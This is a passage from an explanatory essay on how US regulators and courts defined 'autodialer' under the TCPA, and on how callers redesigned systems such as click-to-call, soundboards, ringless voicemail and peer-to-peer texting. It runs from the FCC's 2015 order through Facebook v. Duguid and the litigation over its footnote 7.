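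Two app companies, Glide and TextMe, and a call-center trade group, the Professional Association for Customer Engagement (PACE), asked the FCC to define an autodialer's capacity as what the equipment could do at the time of the call, without modification. The FCC refused in its July 2015 order, which held that an autodialer's capacity "also includes its potential functionalities", so a system could count as one even if it first needed added software.

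The FCC reasoned that under a test based on present ability, someone suing over unwanted calls would have to prove how a system with many functions was configured for each call. It also feared that such a test would exempt nearly all modern dialing equipment. It did set a limit, requiring "more than a theoretical potential" for modification into an autodialer, which a rotary-dial phone, for example, would not meet.

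The same order closed a simpler loophole, in which companies divided the storing and dialing of numbers between them without changing anything for the recipient. A beauty salon had hired one company to store its customers' numbers, and that company had hired another to send the texts. Each argued that its own equipment couldn't both store and dial numbers. The FCC decided that the combined equipment could be an autodialer, because the statute uses the word "system".

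Pai compared the FCC's reading of "capacity" to saying that a one-gallon bucket can hold two gallons because someone could enlarge it. The majority replied that a firm can often modify dialing equipment remotely, without the cost of building anything. I think the majority had a point, because when one software update separates a lawful machine from an unlawful one, a caller can remove the offending feature before anyone looks. But ordinary smartphones are also easy to modify, so the FCC's reading covers them too.

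Pai also disputed the FCC's concern about modern equipment falling outside the law. He argued that if telemarketers had given up random dialing, Congress had achieved what it set out to do, and the agency should ask Congress for new powers to go further. This is a strong argument about the statute's wording but a weaker account of the harm, because people were still getting many unwanted calls from machines that dialed from lists.

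Pai also warned that the broader definition would cover messages people wanted. The Los Angeles Lakers had invited fans to text in messages for the arena's big screen and sent an automatic reply to each one, and lawyers brought a class action over the replies. The broader definition also made robocall bans harder to defend under the Constitution. Courts had upheld the bans as narrowly tailored limits on a method of calling, which is harder to argue if the method includes a device that most Americans carry.

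### The human intervention test and its gaps

The FCC restated in 2015 that an autodialer's basic functions are to dial "without human intervention" and to call "thousands of numbers in a short period of time". How the human intervention test applied to a given system was "a case-by-case determination". Yet the agency rejected PACE's request for a ruling that a dialer is not an autodialer unless it can dial without human intervention, treating it as another version of the argument that only a dialer's present ability counts. PACE had wanted this rule to apply however a call was started, according to Burr & Forman's *FCC Seeks Comment On What Constitutes "Capacity"*.

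Lawyers still saw some room for callers. Venable's *FCC Releases Its Long-Awaited TCPA Ruling* (2015) advised that preview dialers, which show an agent a number and wait for the agent to place the call, had long been considered not covered by the TCPA. This is the easy case because a person acts before every call.

Bulk texting is harder to classify because the FCC's phrase doesn't specify which step a person must perform. A campaign worker might write one message, upload 50,000 numbers and press send, intervening at several points but not for each text. If uploading the list counts as human intervention, almost no machine is an autodialer, because somebody always sets it up. If a person must act when each text is sent, the campaign can avoid the definition by having volunteers click once for each recipient.

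The phrase "without human intervention" also does not settle how much judgment a person must exercise. One volunteer might read about each voter and decide whether to write, while another might click "send" every two seconds on texts that software has already addressed and filled in. The phrase could exclude both methods from the definition, although the second volunteer does little besides click. Callers later built systems that relied on such clicks.

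In the same order, the FCC considered human judgment when deciding a separate issue, who legally makes a text. TextMe's users invited friends by tapping a button, choosing the recipients and tapping again to send. The agency held that the user made those texts because the user decided whether, when and to whom to send them. It reached the opposite result for Glide, whose app allegedly texted a user's whole contact list with little or no control by the user. This test comes closer to capturing what a person contributed, but TextMe also let users choose every contact at once, so three deliberate taps could send a large batch.

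The statute forbids calls made "using" an autodialer, and the FCC interpreted this to mean that a call could violate the ban even if the caller didn't use the autodialing functions. As Pai noted, a person who dialed by hand on such equipment would still break the law. Under that reading, requiring a click for each call protects a caller only if the system couldn't easily be changed to work without clicks.

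### *ACA International v. FCC*

ACA International and other businesses challenged the 2015 order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges set aside the FCC's definition in *ACA International v. FCC* on March 16, 2018, and their reasoning centered on smartphones.

Under the 2015 order, a smartphone that could store and dial numbers had the capacity of an autodialer because its owner could download an app that added a random number generator. It didn't matter whether she downloaded the app or chose each recipient herself. If she got an acquaintance's cellphone number from a mutual friend and texted a party invitation without the acquaintance's consent, the text would be illegal and she would owe $500. If she invited ten people in one group message, she would owe at least $5,000. A campaign volunteer who texted 100 neighbors from a personal phone would owe $50,000 at the same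 rate.

In 2015, the FCC answered the objection that its definition covered ordinary smartphones by saying it had no evidence of anyone suing over their ordinary use. Pai replied in dissent that until then nobody had thought such use was illegal. The court later found such broad coverage unreasonable whether or not anyone sued. Perkins Coie reported that the court objected to the definition's "eye-popping sweep" and held that the TCPA could not reasonably be read to make every smartphone an autodialer.

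The judges didn't say that capacity must always mean present ability. They thought the label mattered less than how much someone would have to do to turn a device into an autodialer, which could range from flipping a switch to rebuilding the machine. They also observed that the smartphone problem would be much smaller if the ban covered only calls that used the autodialing functions, but the challengers hadn't contested the FCC's reading on that point.

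The court's other ground was that the FCC had contradicted itself. Parts of the 2015 order implied that an autodialer must be able to generate random or sequential numbers, while other parts implied that dialing from a list was enough. The court said the agency might be able to adopt either view but not both. It also found that the FCC had called dialing without human intervention a basic function of an autodialer, yet had refused to make it a requirement. Finally, the court said the agency had never explained how dialing "thousands of numbers in a short period" fit into the definition.

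The decision removed a rule, and the court offered no definition to replace it. Within weeks, a federal court in Nevada cited the decision to hold that a system in which workers clicked on each number to dial it was not an autodialer, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018). Ropes & Gray still advised businesses to keep complying in *D.C. Circuit Rolls Back the FCC’s Expansive Order Targeting Telephone Marketing* (2018), since plaintiffs had filed more than 4,000 TCPA complaints in 2017 and the damages provisions were unchanged. Other courts disagreed about the definition until the Supreme Court settled it in 2021.

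### Why the definition was so hard to write

Each reading of the definition draws the line in a different place. The table applies four of them to equipment from the disputes above.

| An autodialer is equipment that... | Random-number dialer | Predictive dialer with no number generator | Ordinary smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a number generator, used or not | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
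| could acquire a generator through new software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| stores numbers and dials them, from any source | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| dials without a person acting on each call | Covered | Covered | Covered for some uses, such as automatic replies |

The first definition is technical because it names a component. A firm can check for that component before buying a dialer, and people who send party invitations from their phones don't risk being sued. But manufacturers can leave the component out, and by 2003 the industry had little use for it anyway. The other definitions are functional because they describe what equipment does or could do. They still apply when designs change, but they could also cover ordinary phones, which now do most of what a call center's machines did in 1991.

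The last definition comes closest to separating the call center from the smartphone, but it's also the one that callers can satisfy with a click. A regulator could add a volume threshold, for example by covering only equipment that contacts more than 1,000 people an hour without a person acting on each message. That would exclude group texts. The FCC came close to this when it referred to "thousands of numbers", but it never set a figure or said whether high volume was necessary. Womble Bond Dickinson's *FCC Addresses TCPA ATDS Definition in Win for P2P Texting Platforms* (2020) explained that the FCC stopped treating volume as a sign of an autodialer in 2020.

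A law on AI-written political messages would have the same problem. If it covered any software that composes text, it would cover the suggested replies on a volunteer's phone. If it named a particular kind of model, developers could switch to another, much as telemarketers switched from dialing random numbers to dialing from lists.

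## How callers kept the volume and put a person back in the process, 2009 to 2022

While regulators and judges argued over what an autodialer was, callers redesigned their systems to stay outside the robocall rules. Click-to-call and peer-to-peer texting required a person to act on every call or text, so the sender could deny that it dialed without human intervention. With soundboards, a person controlled recorded clips. Vendors of ringless voicemail did not add a person, but argued that a message that reaches a mailbox without ringing the phone isn't a call.

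### Click-to-call systems

In a click-to-call system, software does most of what a predictive dialer does, but a clerk starts each call by clicking. Morrison Foerster's *Human Intervention Calling System Dooms TCPA Claim* describes the version that the debt collector Stellar Recovery rented from LiveVox. A "clicker agent" saw a phone number on a screen and clicked a box to confirm the call. When someone answered, the clicker passed the call to a "closer agent", who did the talking. The clicker couldn't start a call if no closer was free.

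A man sued Stellar in Florida, saying it kept calling after he told it that it had the wrong person. He lost in 2016 because a person had to start each call. He had also argued, based on the FCC's 2015 order, which was still in force, that the system had the potential to become an autodialer. The judge said Stellar could in theory hire programmers to rewrite the software, but called this a "pointless endeavor". The law firm Morrison Foerster advised other companies to choose systems in which human intervention is essential.

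Melanie Glasser, a frequent Hilton guest, sued Hilton Grand Vacations, which sells timeshares, over a similar system. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2018), described how it worked:

1. Software took a customer's name and cellphone number from a list and showed them to a clerk.
2. The clerk clicked "Make Call".
3. A server dialed the number and worked out whether it had reached a live person, an answering machine or a busy line.
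4. If it had reached a person, the system transferred the call to a sales agent.

Glasser argued that the click only put the number in a queue, and that a computer dialed it later with no human involved. The judge thought it didn't matter that the computer dialed, because no call could go out until a clerk clicked. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agreed in 2020. According to Hilton Grand Vacations' *Brief in Opposition* (2021), which asked the Supreme Court not to take the case, the appeals judges compared the click to telling a smartphone to dial a stored contact.

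The comparison is generous to Hilton, because someone who calls a friend from a smartphone picks the friend and does the talking, while software picked Hilton's customers and employees other than the clerks talked to them. Hilton's expert did testify that a clerk could decline to make a call. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District of New Jersey Grants Summary Judgment in Favor of Defendant* (2019) reports that Maurice Collins alleged 206 calls in ten months from the National Student Loan Program, whose clerks could neither choose a number nor skip one. The court ruled that the human intervention was enough, even if it was minimal.

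Having clerks click to launch each call was also cheap. The predictive dialer in the earlier example placed 40 calls a minute to keep ten agents busy. Two clerks, each clicking once every three seconds, could launch as many. At a hypothetical wage of $120 each for an eight-hour day, they would add about 1.25 cents to the cost of each call. Hilton Grand Vacations described its equipment as more expensive and less efficient than an automatic dialer, and said it had chosen it to comply with the FCC's view of the law.

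The clerk may also have helped customers. Hilton's screens showed how many sales agents were free, and the system would not place a call if none were, which reduces the silent calls that people had complained about in 2003. Some customers still had to wait, and the same screens showed how many were on hold.

Vendors often sold clicking and automatic systems side by side, so judges had to decide how much of a platform to examine. Stellar, which had won with LiveVox's clicking system, lost another case over its use of other LiveVox calling modes, according to the National Law Review's *Court Holds LiveVox Dialer ATDS and Defendant's CEO Personally Liable*. In the Ninth Circuit's *Richard Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC* (2022), the plaintiff pointed out that LiveVox's clicking and automatic dialers shared a database and that a customer could easily switch between them. The judges replied that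 switching took at least five steps and that the two dialers ran on separate servers. The plaintiff would have lost anyway, because the Supreme Court had already narrowed the definition of an autodialer.

### Soundboards

Since September 2009, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required a seller to get the customer's written agreement before making a call that "delivers a prerecorded message". The rule covers telemarketing, so it doesn't apply to ordinary campaign calls. The TCPA's voice trigger does apply to them, and it also depends on the word "prerecorded". Soundboards raised the question of whether a call is prerecorded when a person chooses the recordings.

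A soundboard operator listens to the customer and presses buttons to play recorded clips. If no clip fits, the operator can break in and speak. The industry's trade group claimed that recordings get disclaimers right every time and let call centers employ people whom customers would otherwise struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). An operator can also run several calls at once.

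In 2009 Call Assistant asked the FTC's staff whether the new rule covered its soundboard calls. The company said that live agents heard every word the customer spoke and could interrupt any recording. The staff replied that the rule didn't prohibit such calls, because a live person controlled what the customer heard. They limited this opinion to companies that worked as Call Assistant had described.

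Customers complained that the recorded answers didn't fit their questions, that no live person came on when they asked for one, and that the caller hung up on them. Some companies routinely had one operator handle several conversations at once, and some cited the 2009 letter in their defense when customers sued. In 2016 a trade group representative told the staff that no call center would use soundboards if each agent could manage only one call at a time, because the equipment paid for itself only by raising the number of calls an agent could handle.

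That admission undercuts the 2009 reasoning, which depended on one person attending to one customer. In November 2016 the FTC's staff withdrew the letter, effective the following May. They wrote that a person can't hold separate conversations with several customers at once in his or her own voice. They also relied on the rule's plain wording, since a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message.

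The second reason covers more than the first because it also applies to an operator who handles one call at a time and breaks in when asked. The staff approved that practice in 2009, but it now required written consent. The trade group said the FTC should punish the companies that misused the technology and leave the others alone. A limit of one live call per operator would have done that, and call logs would have shown who broke it. But the industry itself said such a limit would have ended the business.

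The Soundboard Association sued, and in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2017) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the staff's new reading, though it acknowledged that a soundboard call "differs markedly" from a traditional robocall because a person is on the line. In April 2018 the D.C. Circuit vacated that decision and dismissed the case, with one judge dissenting. The majority reasoned that a staff letter doesn't bind the FTC's commissioners and is not a final decision that anyone can challenge in court. The association could still take the question to the commissioners. The appeals court never decided whether a soundboard call is a robocall, and the staff's 2016 view stayed in place.

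### Ringless voicemail

The sender of a ringless voicemail records one message and supplies a list of phone numbers, and software places the recording directly on the phone company's voicemail server for each number. The recipient has no chance to hang up, and the message gets past the call-blocking apps that people use against robocalls.

In March 2017 a company called All About the Message asked the FCC to declare that the TCPA did not apply to this service. The message was plainly prerecorded, so the company argued that delivering it was not a "call". It said that its software only connected one landline to another, that nothing passed through the customer's phone line, and that no call appeared on the customer's bill.

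The Republican National Committee and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the proposal, and the committee argued that requiring consent would improperly restrict political speech. The FCC received more than 8,000 comments, almost all opposed, and the company tried to withdraw its request in June 2017. Perdue for Senate, the campaign committee of former Georgia senator David Perdue, raised the same question in July 2021 and withdrew its petition that November.

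The FCC ruled anyway, in *Petition for Declaratory Ruling of All About the Message, LLC* (2022). It compared ringless voicemail to a text sent from a website, which also goes to a carrier's server first and which the FCC had classed as a call in 2015. In both cases the sender uses the person's cellphone number to direct the message. The FCC also relied on a dictionary definition of calling as trying to get into communication with someone by telephone. It concluded that the effect on the recipient was the same, since people have to spend time deleting the messages, their mailboxes fill up, and some phones still ring once. The FCC replied to the Republican committee that the ruling applied regardless of the message's content.

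The ruling came more than five years after the petition, but most telemarketers had already stayed away from ringless voicemail. McGuireWoods' *FCC Drops Message That Ringless Voicemails Are Subject to TCPA* (2022) reports that vendors marketed the technology as a loophole, but that it never gained much traction because telemarketers doubted that courts and the FCC would agree. Several federal courts had ruled from 2018 onward that ringless voicemails were calls. The TCPA did not define "call", and this helped the regulator because the word was broad enough to cover a new design. A sender who guessed wrong risked owing $500 a message.

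### How a peer-to-peer texting platform works

Peer-to-peer texting suited political campaigns best of the four designs. It works like this:

1. The campaign uploads a list of voters and writes a script.
2. The software fills in each voter's name and number.
3. A volunteer, at a computer or on a phone app, presses "send" for each text.
4. If a voter replies, the volunteer can write back.

Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign popularized the method with a platform called Hustle, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of the Political Text Message*. Campaigns in both parties then used Hustle and competitors such as GetThru and RumbleUp.

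Vendors advertised the platforms' speed. The National Consumer Law Center's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020) quotes one vendor that promised 1,500 texts an hour and another that promised 200 a minute. One person doing all the clicking would have 2.4 seconds for each text at the first rate and 0.3 seconds at the second.

At 1,500 texts an hour, a campaign can text 100,000 voters in about 67 hours of clicking. Before the platform's charges, the labor costs $1,000 at the invented wage of $120 a day, or nothing if volunteers do the clicking. The earlier figures at the same wage were $1,200 for 100,000 recorded calls and $200,000 for 100,000 calls by paid callers. Clicking therefore costs about as little as the machines that Congress restricted in 1991.

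### The senders' case

Campaigns answer that texting voters is ordinary organizing, so wages are the wrong comparison. Volunteers have long knocked on doors and phoned strangers using lists and scripts that other people prepared, and they aren't considered machines for it. A text is also easier to ignore than a doorbell, and a voter who replies can reach a person. The argument grew stronger in 2020, when the pandemic almost stopped door-to-door canvassing.

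Courts and regulators had also pointed campaigns toward this method. When the Eighth Circuit upheld Minnesota's robocall law in 1995, it listed volunteers among the alternatives open to a candidate who couldn't use recordings. In 2016 the FCC told campaigns that they could send "manually placed" texts without consent. A campaign that guessed wrong about what counted as manual could owe $500 a text, or $750,000 for one hour in which a volunteer sent 1,500 texts.

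Supporters also argue that the texts get people to vote. The Regulatory Review cites a study in which registered voters aged 27 to 50 who received texts encouraging them to vote in 2018 turned out at a rate almost 8 percent higher than others of their age. That comparison shows that the texts raised turnout only if the senders chose the recipients at random, since campaigns tend to text people who are already likely to vote. The same article gives a 95 percent open rate and an average response time of 90 seconds, which are claims by the vendor RumbleUp about its own product.

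### Lawsuits against campaigns and the P2P Alliance petition

Some recipients doubted that a volunteer had sent their texts, and by mid-2020 people had sued Donald Trump's campaign in Illinois, Sanders's 2020 campaign in Minnesota, and the state politician Renee Unterman in Georgia. Because the TCPA defines an autodialer by its capacity, the plaintiffs had to show what the platform could do as well as how the campaign had used it. The complaints against Trump's campaign and Unterman cited the instant confirmation a recipient got after texting "stop" as evidence that the system could send texts with nobody clicking. The FCC had said in 2015 that such a confirmation didn't itself break the law, but that did not settle what the confirmation showed about the equipment.

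The P2P Alliance, a group of companies that provide or use peer-to-peer texting, had already asked the FCC in May 2018 to confirm that its texts fell outside the TCPA. It said that its platforms had no random or sequential number generator and that a person had to send each text. That person, it said, could send the prepared script, change it, or write a new message.

The alliance also said that people who received non-political texts had given the sender their numbers, but it did not say this about political texts. Whether a click counted as human involvement therefore mattered more to a campaign texting from a voter file than to a school, which could rely on parents' consent.

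The Republican National Committee, the NAACP and Vote.org, a voter registration group, supported the petition. The National Consumer Law Center and other consumer groups opposed it.

### The June 2020 ruling

In *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau, a staff office below the commissioners, ruled that a system is not an autodialer if it can't send a text "without a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". How many texts the system sends, and how fast, do not affect whether it is an autodialer. The bureau thus dropped the idea, which the FCC had repeated in 2015, that calling thousands of numbers in a short time was a basic function of an autodialer.

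The bureau did not find that any platform met this test. It said the record had too few facts to show whether the platforms worked as the alliance claimed, and it granted the petition only to the extent that they did. It also did not explain how "manually dialing" applies to a volunteer who presses "send" on a text that software has already addressed. Platforms still took the ruling as approval. The Regulatory Review called it a green light, and Hustle published a Q&A page to reassure its users. ACA International (2020), the debt collectors' trade group, cautioned its members that a bureau ruling might carry less weight as precedent.

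### The objection that the person's part is too small to matter

Before the ruling, the National Consumer Law Center had argued that sending so many texts so quickly leaves the individual's role "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". It warned that telemarketers would move to peer-to-peer systems to escape the TCPA. The FCC bureau replied that Congress had meant to stop only calls that use an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. A caller whose equipment falls outside the autodialer definition is therefore not "evading" the law.

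In July 2020, the center and five other groups asked the full commission to reverse the bureau. The National Consumer Law Center said the volunteers appeared to have no say over the words, the timing or the recipients, and that their only job was to click so that the campaign could claim a human had intervened. The alliance had said that senders can edit the texts. Both accounts could be true, since a volunteer may be free to rewrite a script but never have time to do it. The bureau had the power to request the platforms' records, and the intervals between clicks would have shown which account fit better.

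The center also relied on *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, decided two months before the ruling. In that 2020 case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that clicking "send" in a mass-texting program is not the same as dialing. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, even an "on" switch would count as human intervention and no system would ever be automatic. The bureau did not mention the case. But *Duran* is less similar to peer-to-peer texting than the center suggested, because the nightclub used programs that could text a whole list with one click. A campaign volunteer clicks once for each voter, and the court's reasoning does not settle whether that is enough human intervention.

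The center had a stronger argument about volume. The bureau wrote in one paragraph that high volume was "not determinative" of whether a system is an autodialer, and in another that it was "not probative", meaning that it wasn't even evidence. The first statement is reasonable, since a thousand volunteers can send a great many texts by hand. The second is hard to defend, because if one person's account sends 200 texts a minute, the rate is good evidence that no one is acting on each one.

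Two years later the full commission based its ringless voicemail decision on the effect on the recipient. A voter who gets an unwanted text can't tell whether a volunteer clicked send or a server sent it automatically, so the same approach applied to texts would have favored the consumer groups. The statute partly explains the difference. Congress left "call" undefined but defined an autodialer by its equipment, so the bureau had less room to base its decision on the recipient's experience.

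### How many political texts and calls

On election day in 2020, The Regulatory Review reported early estimates that Americans would have received 3 billion peer-to-peer texts and robocalls over the campaign, about a dozen for every adult. It also reported that Republican groups had sent more than six times as many peer-to-peer texts as Democratic groups since June, and that Democrats had sent almost a billion texts in September.

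These figures conflict. If Democrats sent almost a billion texts in September alone, and Republicans sent six times the Democratic total, Republicans sent nearly 6 billion, almost twice the 3 billion estimated for both parties' texts and robocalls combined. The ratio may date from before the Democrats' September effort, or the September figure may include other kinds of text. The 3 billion estimate is also a forecast from before the polls closed, and it combines texts that volunteers sent with calls that machines made, which the law treats differently.

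The National Consumer Law Center (2020) gave a larger total of more than 58 billion automated calls to Americans in 2019. That figure includes calls from debt collectors and scammers, so it reveals little about political calling. The center's appeal also cited about a million complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls and texts, about 37,000 of which mentioned texts. Complaints are a poor measure of volume, and these figures do not separate campaigns from other senders.

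The TCPA doesn't require anyone to report how many messages they send, because its definitions don't depend on volume. Phone companies can count texts but can't always tell which are political, and each platform can count only its own traffic. A legislature that wanted to cap political messages would first have to require senders to keep and disclose the counts.

### Telling evasion from lawful redesign

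Consumer groups called peer-to-peer texting an evasion because of its purpose, quoting Kory Langhofer, an Arizona elections lawyer who believed that developers had designed the apps to escape the ban on automatic texts. But motive is a poor test of evasion, since people who comply with a law also change their conduct because of it. Hilton chose its equipment because of the FCC's rules, and a company that replaces recordings with live callers because of the law is doing what Congress wanted.

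The bureau's answer has the opposite fault. If a caller outside the definition can never be evading the law, then even a trivial redesign that takes a caller outside it is not evasion, and the term is useless.

It's more useful to ask whether the added person restores something that automation took away. In 1991 the congressional committees pointed to two such things, the limit that human labor put on the number of calls and a live caller's ability to respond to the person who answered. Click-to-call and peer-to-peer texting both look like evasion by the first measure, since a click costs about a penny and barely limits volume. The designs differ on the second. A soundboard operator handling one call can respond to the customer, but an operator handling several often can't, and ringless voicemail removes even the recipient's chance to refuse.

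The amount of human labor in peer-to-peer texting depends on what happens after the first text. If 5 percent of 100,000 voters reply and a volunteer spends one minute on each reply, the replies take about 83 hours, more than the 67 hours of clicking that sent the texts. A campaign that staffs those replies has put real labor back into the process, and the senders' comparison with canvassing is a good one. If the campaign ignores the replies, or later hands them to an AI system, little human labor remains beyond the clicking. The 2020 ruling treats both cases alike because its test depends only on how each text is sent.

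## How the Supreme Court narrowed the definition, and what followed, 2018 to 2026

Campaigns needed volunteers to click "send" on each text only if software that texts a stored list could count as an autodialer. In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's definition of an autodialer, which left courts to decide mainly from the wording of the statute whether such software qualified. By the end of 2020, six federal appeals courts had split three to three on the question.

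### The split between appeals courts

The broad reading first prevailed in the Ninth Circuit's *Marks v. Crunch San Diego, LLC* (2018). Jordan Marks joined a Crunch Fitness gym in 2012 and received three texts from it over eleven months. His phone company charged him for each one. A gym employee chose the recipients from a stored list of customers and prospects, wrote the message and set the time, and a web service called Textmunication sent the texts.

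The judges found the definition ambiguous, so they looked at the rest of the Act. It allows autodialed calls to people who have consented, and a caller can only use that permission by dialing from a list of those people. Congress had also amended the Act in 2015 without changing the definition, which the judges took as tacit approval of the FCC's broad view. They held that equipment is an autodialer if it stores numbers and dials them automatically, even if a person has to start it. They reasoned that someone always has to start the equipment, and quoted a sales pitch from the time of the Act that compared doing so to "turning on a radio".

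The Second Circuit took the same side in *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc* (2020). Radames Duran had texted a code to a Queens nightclub to get into a party free, and the club then texted him about its events for more than a year and a half. He counted at least 300 messages and the club counted 121. Even the club's count would come to $60,500 at $500 in damages per message. The judges mainly argued that a machine that uses a number generator to store numbers must also have produced them, so "store" would add nothing to the statute if the generator requirement applied to both "store" and "produce". The Sixth Circuit joined them in 2020, according to the law firm Troutman's *A Chainsaw, Rather than a Scalpel* (2021).

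The Third Circuit had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Dominguez v. Yahoo* (2018). Dominguez bought a phone with a reassigned number, whose previous owner had asked for a text whenever an email arrived. He couldn't stop the texts and received 27,800 of them in 17 months, according to CA3blog's *New opinion — TCPA provides no relief from text-message avalanche*. At $500 each, that would be $13.9 million. He lost because he had no evidence that Yahoo's system had the "present capacity" to generate random or sequential telephone numbers and dial them, according to Balch's *Third Circuit Applies ACA on ATDS Issue Requiring Present Capacity* (2018). The Ninth Circuit dismissed that requirement as an "unreasoned assumption" because the Third Circuit hadn't explained why the definition included it.

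In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), the click-to-call case, the Eleventh Circuit held that the definition requires a number generator. The majority acknowledged that the FCC had tried to fill a gap in the law with a broad reading, as Ad Law Access' *The Eleventh Circuit Weighs In On ATDS Definition* (2020) reported, but it worried that such a reading would extend the law to smartphones and voice assistants. Judge Beverly Martin replied in dissent that those devices need a person's involvement and can't dial many numbers at once, according to a legal alert on JD Supra.

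A month later came the Seventh Circuit's *Ali Gadelhak v. AT&T Services, Incorporated* (2020). AT&T had sent Ali Gadelhak five survey questions in Spanish. He was not a customer, didn't speak Spanish, and had put his number on the Do Not Call Registry. Judge Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote that the definition was "enough to make a grammarian throw down her pen". She listed four things that the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" might describe:

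- **How the equipment stores or produces numbers.** Equipment that only dials from a customer list falls outside the definition.
- **The telephone numbers themselves.** The definition covers only numbers that a generator made up, as the trial judge had held.
- **Only the word "produce".** Any equipment that stores numbers and dials them counts, as the Ninth Circuit had held.
- **How the equipment calls the numbers.** It doesn't matter where the numbers came from. No court had adopted this reading.

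Barrett concluded that the phrase describes both storing and producing. The trial judge's reading would have required adding the word "generated" to the statute, and Gadelhak's would have required rearranging the sentence. A weakness of her own reading was that a number generator doesn't obviously store anything, but she answered that in 1991 some devices generated numbers and kept them in a file for a significant time before dialing them.

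The split meant that a sender's liability depended on where the recipient sued. If a campaign in late 2020 had used software to text 10,000 people in Los Angeles and 10,000 in Atlanta from a voter list, without their consent and without anyone clicking to send each text, the Los Angeles recipients could have claimed $5 million. The Atlanta recipients would have had no autodialer claim unless the software also contained a number generator. EPIC, a privacy organization, and another consumer group had warned the Seventh Circuit that exempting list dialers would invite "easy circumvention", according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Consumers Can Sue for Automated Texts* (2020).

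### *Facebook v. Duguid*

Noah Duguid, who lived in Montana, received texts from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser. He had no Facebook account, and the texts kept coming after he asked Facebook to stop. The Supreme Court noted that the previous owner of his phone number might have registered it, according to Courthouse News' *Texts from Facebook aren't illegal robocalls, high court rules*. Duguid sued in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit relied on *Marks* to let the case go forward. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on April 1, 2021.

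Justice Sotomayor's opinion began with grammar. She relied on the "series-qualifier canon", a rule of thumb that a modifier at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, and reasoned that "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to storing as well as producing. Her example, quoted in SFist's *A Man Went After Facebook for Sending Him an Unwanted Text* (2021), was a teacher who tells students not to complete or check homework using homework-help websites. Nobody would understand this as a ban on completing homework without the websites. Shanor pointed out that the Court quoted the rule from a treatise by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner, Duguid's lawyer.

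The Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. Facebook's system did not have that capacity.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to the weight the Court gave the series-qualifier canon. He thought that judges who treat such rules as fixed would reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". In "the driver stopped and shouted angrily", for example, "angrily" describes only the shouting, although it ends the list. Readers know this from the sentence's meaning, which Alito thought would usually settle such questions. According to NBC Connecticut, Sotomayor replied in a footnote that she agreed the canons were flexible, but that judges should not rely mainly on their own feel for language. Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, sided with Alito.

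Six appeals courts had split evenly over the definition's grammar, and Congress probably did not consult the Supreme Court's preferred rule when it wrote the definition in 1991. A legislature that wants a definition to cover list dialers should therefore say so directly instead of relying on the position of a clause.

The Court's second argument was that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones", because they can store numbers and dial them. An owner could then owe damages for using speed dial or sending an automatic reply. The Second Circuit had tried to avoid this result in *Duran* by treating a tap on a contact's name as dialing that person, but a click on "send" in a mass-texting program as telling the machine to dial. That distinction protects someone who calls a friend but not someone whose phone replies automatically. The worry had some basis, since lawyers had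 already sued the Los Angeles Lakers over automatic replies to fans.

Sotomayor also declined to use human intervention to distinguish phones from call centers, and the Court based its definition on the number generator instead. She wrote in a footnote, quoted in Rumberger's *High Court Weighs In On Auto Dialer Definition Under TCPA*, that all devices need some human intervention and that the Court would not undertake "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much". The FCC had treated dialing without human intervention as an autodialer's basic function since 2003, and companies had designed their systems around that interpretation.

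Its third argument was that this reading fit the harms Congress had described, such as blocked emergency lines. Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's reading would take a chainsaw to problems on which Congress had meant to use a scalpel. But Congress also worried about the number of calls people received, and a list dialer can call as many people as a random one.

Duguid warned that the ruling would "unleash" a "torrent of robocalls" and argued that number generators were nearly obsolete. According to the law firm Severson, the Court answered that this might be true but that it could not "rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". It said his quarrel was with Congress. VOA reported that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo responded that companies could now subject the public to "a nonstop wave of unwanted calls and texts". Congress has not changed the definition.

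### The footnote about stored lists

Plaintiffs soon used the Court's footnote 7 to argue that list dialers were still covered. The footnote addressed the objection that "store" would add nothing to the definition if storing numbers also required a number generator. The Court said Congress might have included both "store" and "produce" to be thorough. It also suggested that an autodialer might store numbers without producing them, by using a random number generator to decide the order in which to pick numbers from a "preproduced list" and then storing them to dial later.

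Plaintiffs then argued that software is an autodialer if it uses a random number to choose whom to text from a stored list. For example, a shop's software might draw a random number between 1 and 1,000, get 417, and text the customer in row 417 of a spreadsheet. Software that texts the rows in order could also qualify, because it generates row numbers in sequence. Almost any program that texts a list does one or the other, so this argument would have brought back most of the liability that the Court had just removed.

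In *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail*, the defense lawyer Eric Troutman (2021) complained that the footnote undermined the old human intervention standard and replaced it with a rule that was hard to apply.

David Borden made the plaintiffs' argument in the Ninth Circuit case *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022). He had given his phone number on Progressive's website to get a life insurance quote, and eFinancial then sent him marketing texts. He alleged that its software assigned each customer a sequential "LeadID" and used a number generator to decide whom to text next, based on the days since the customer filled in the form.

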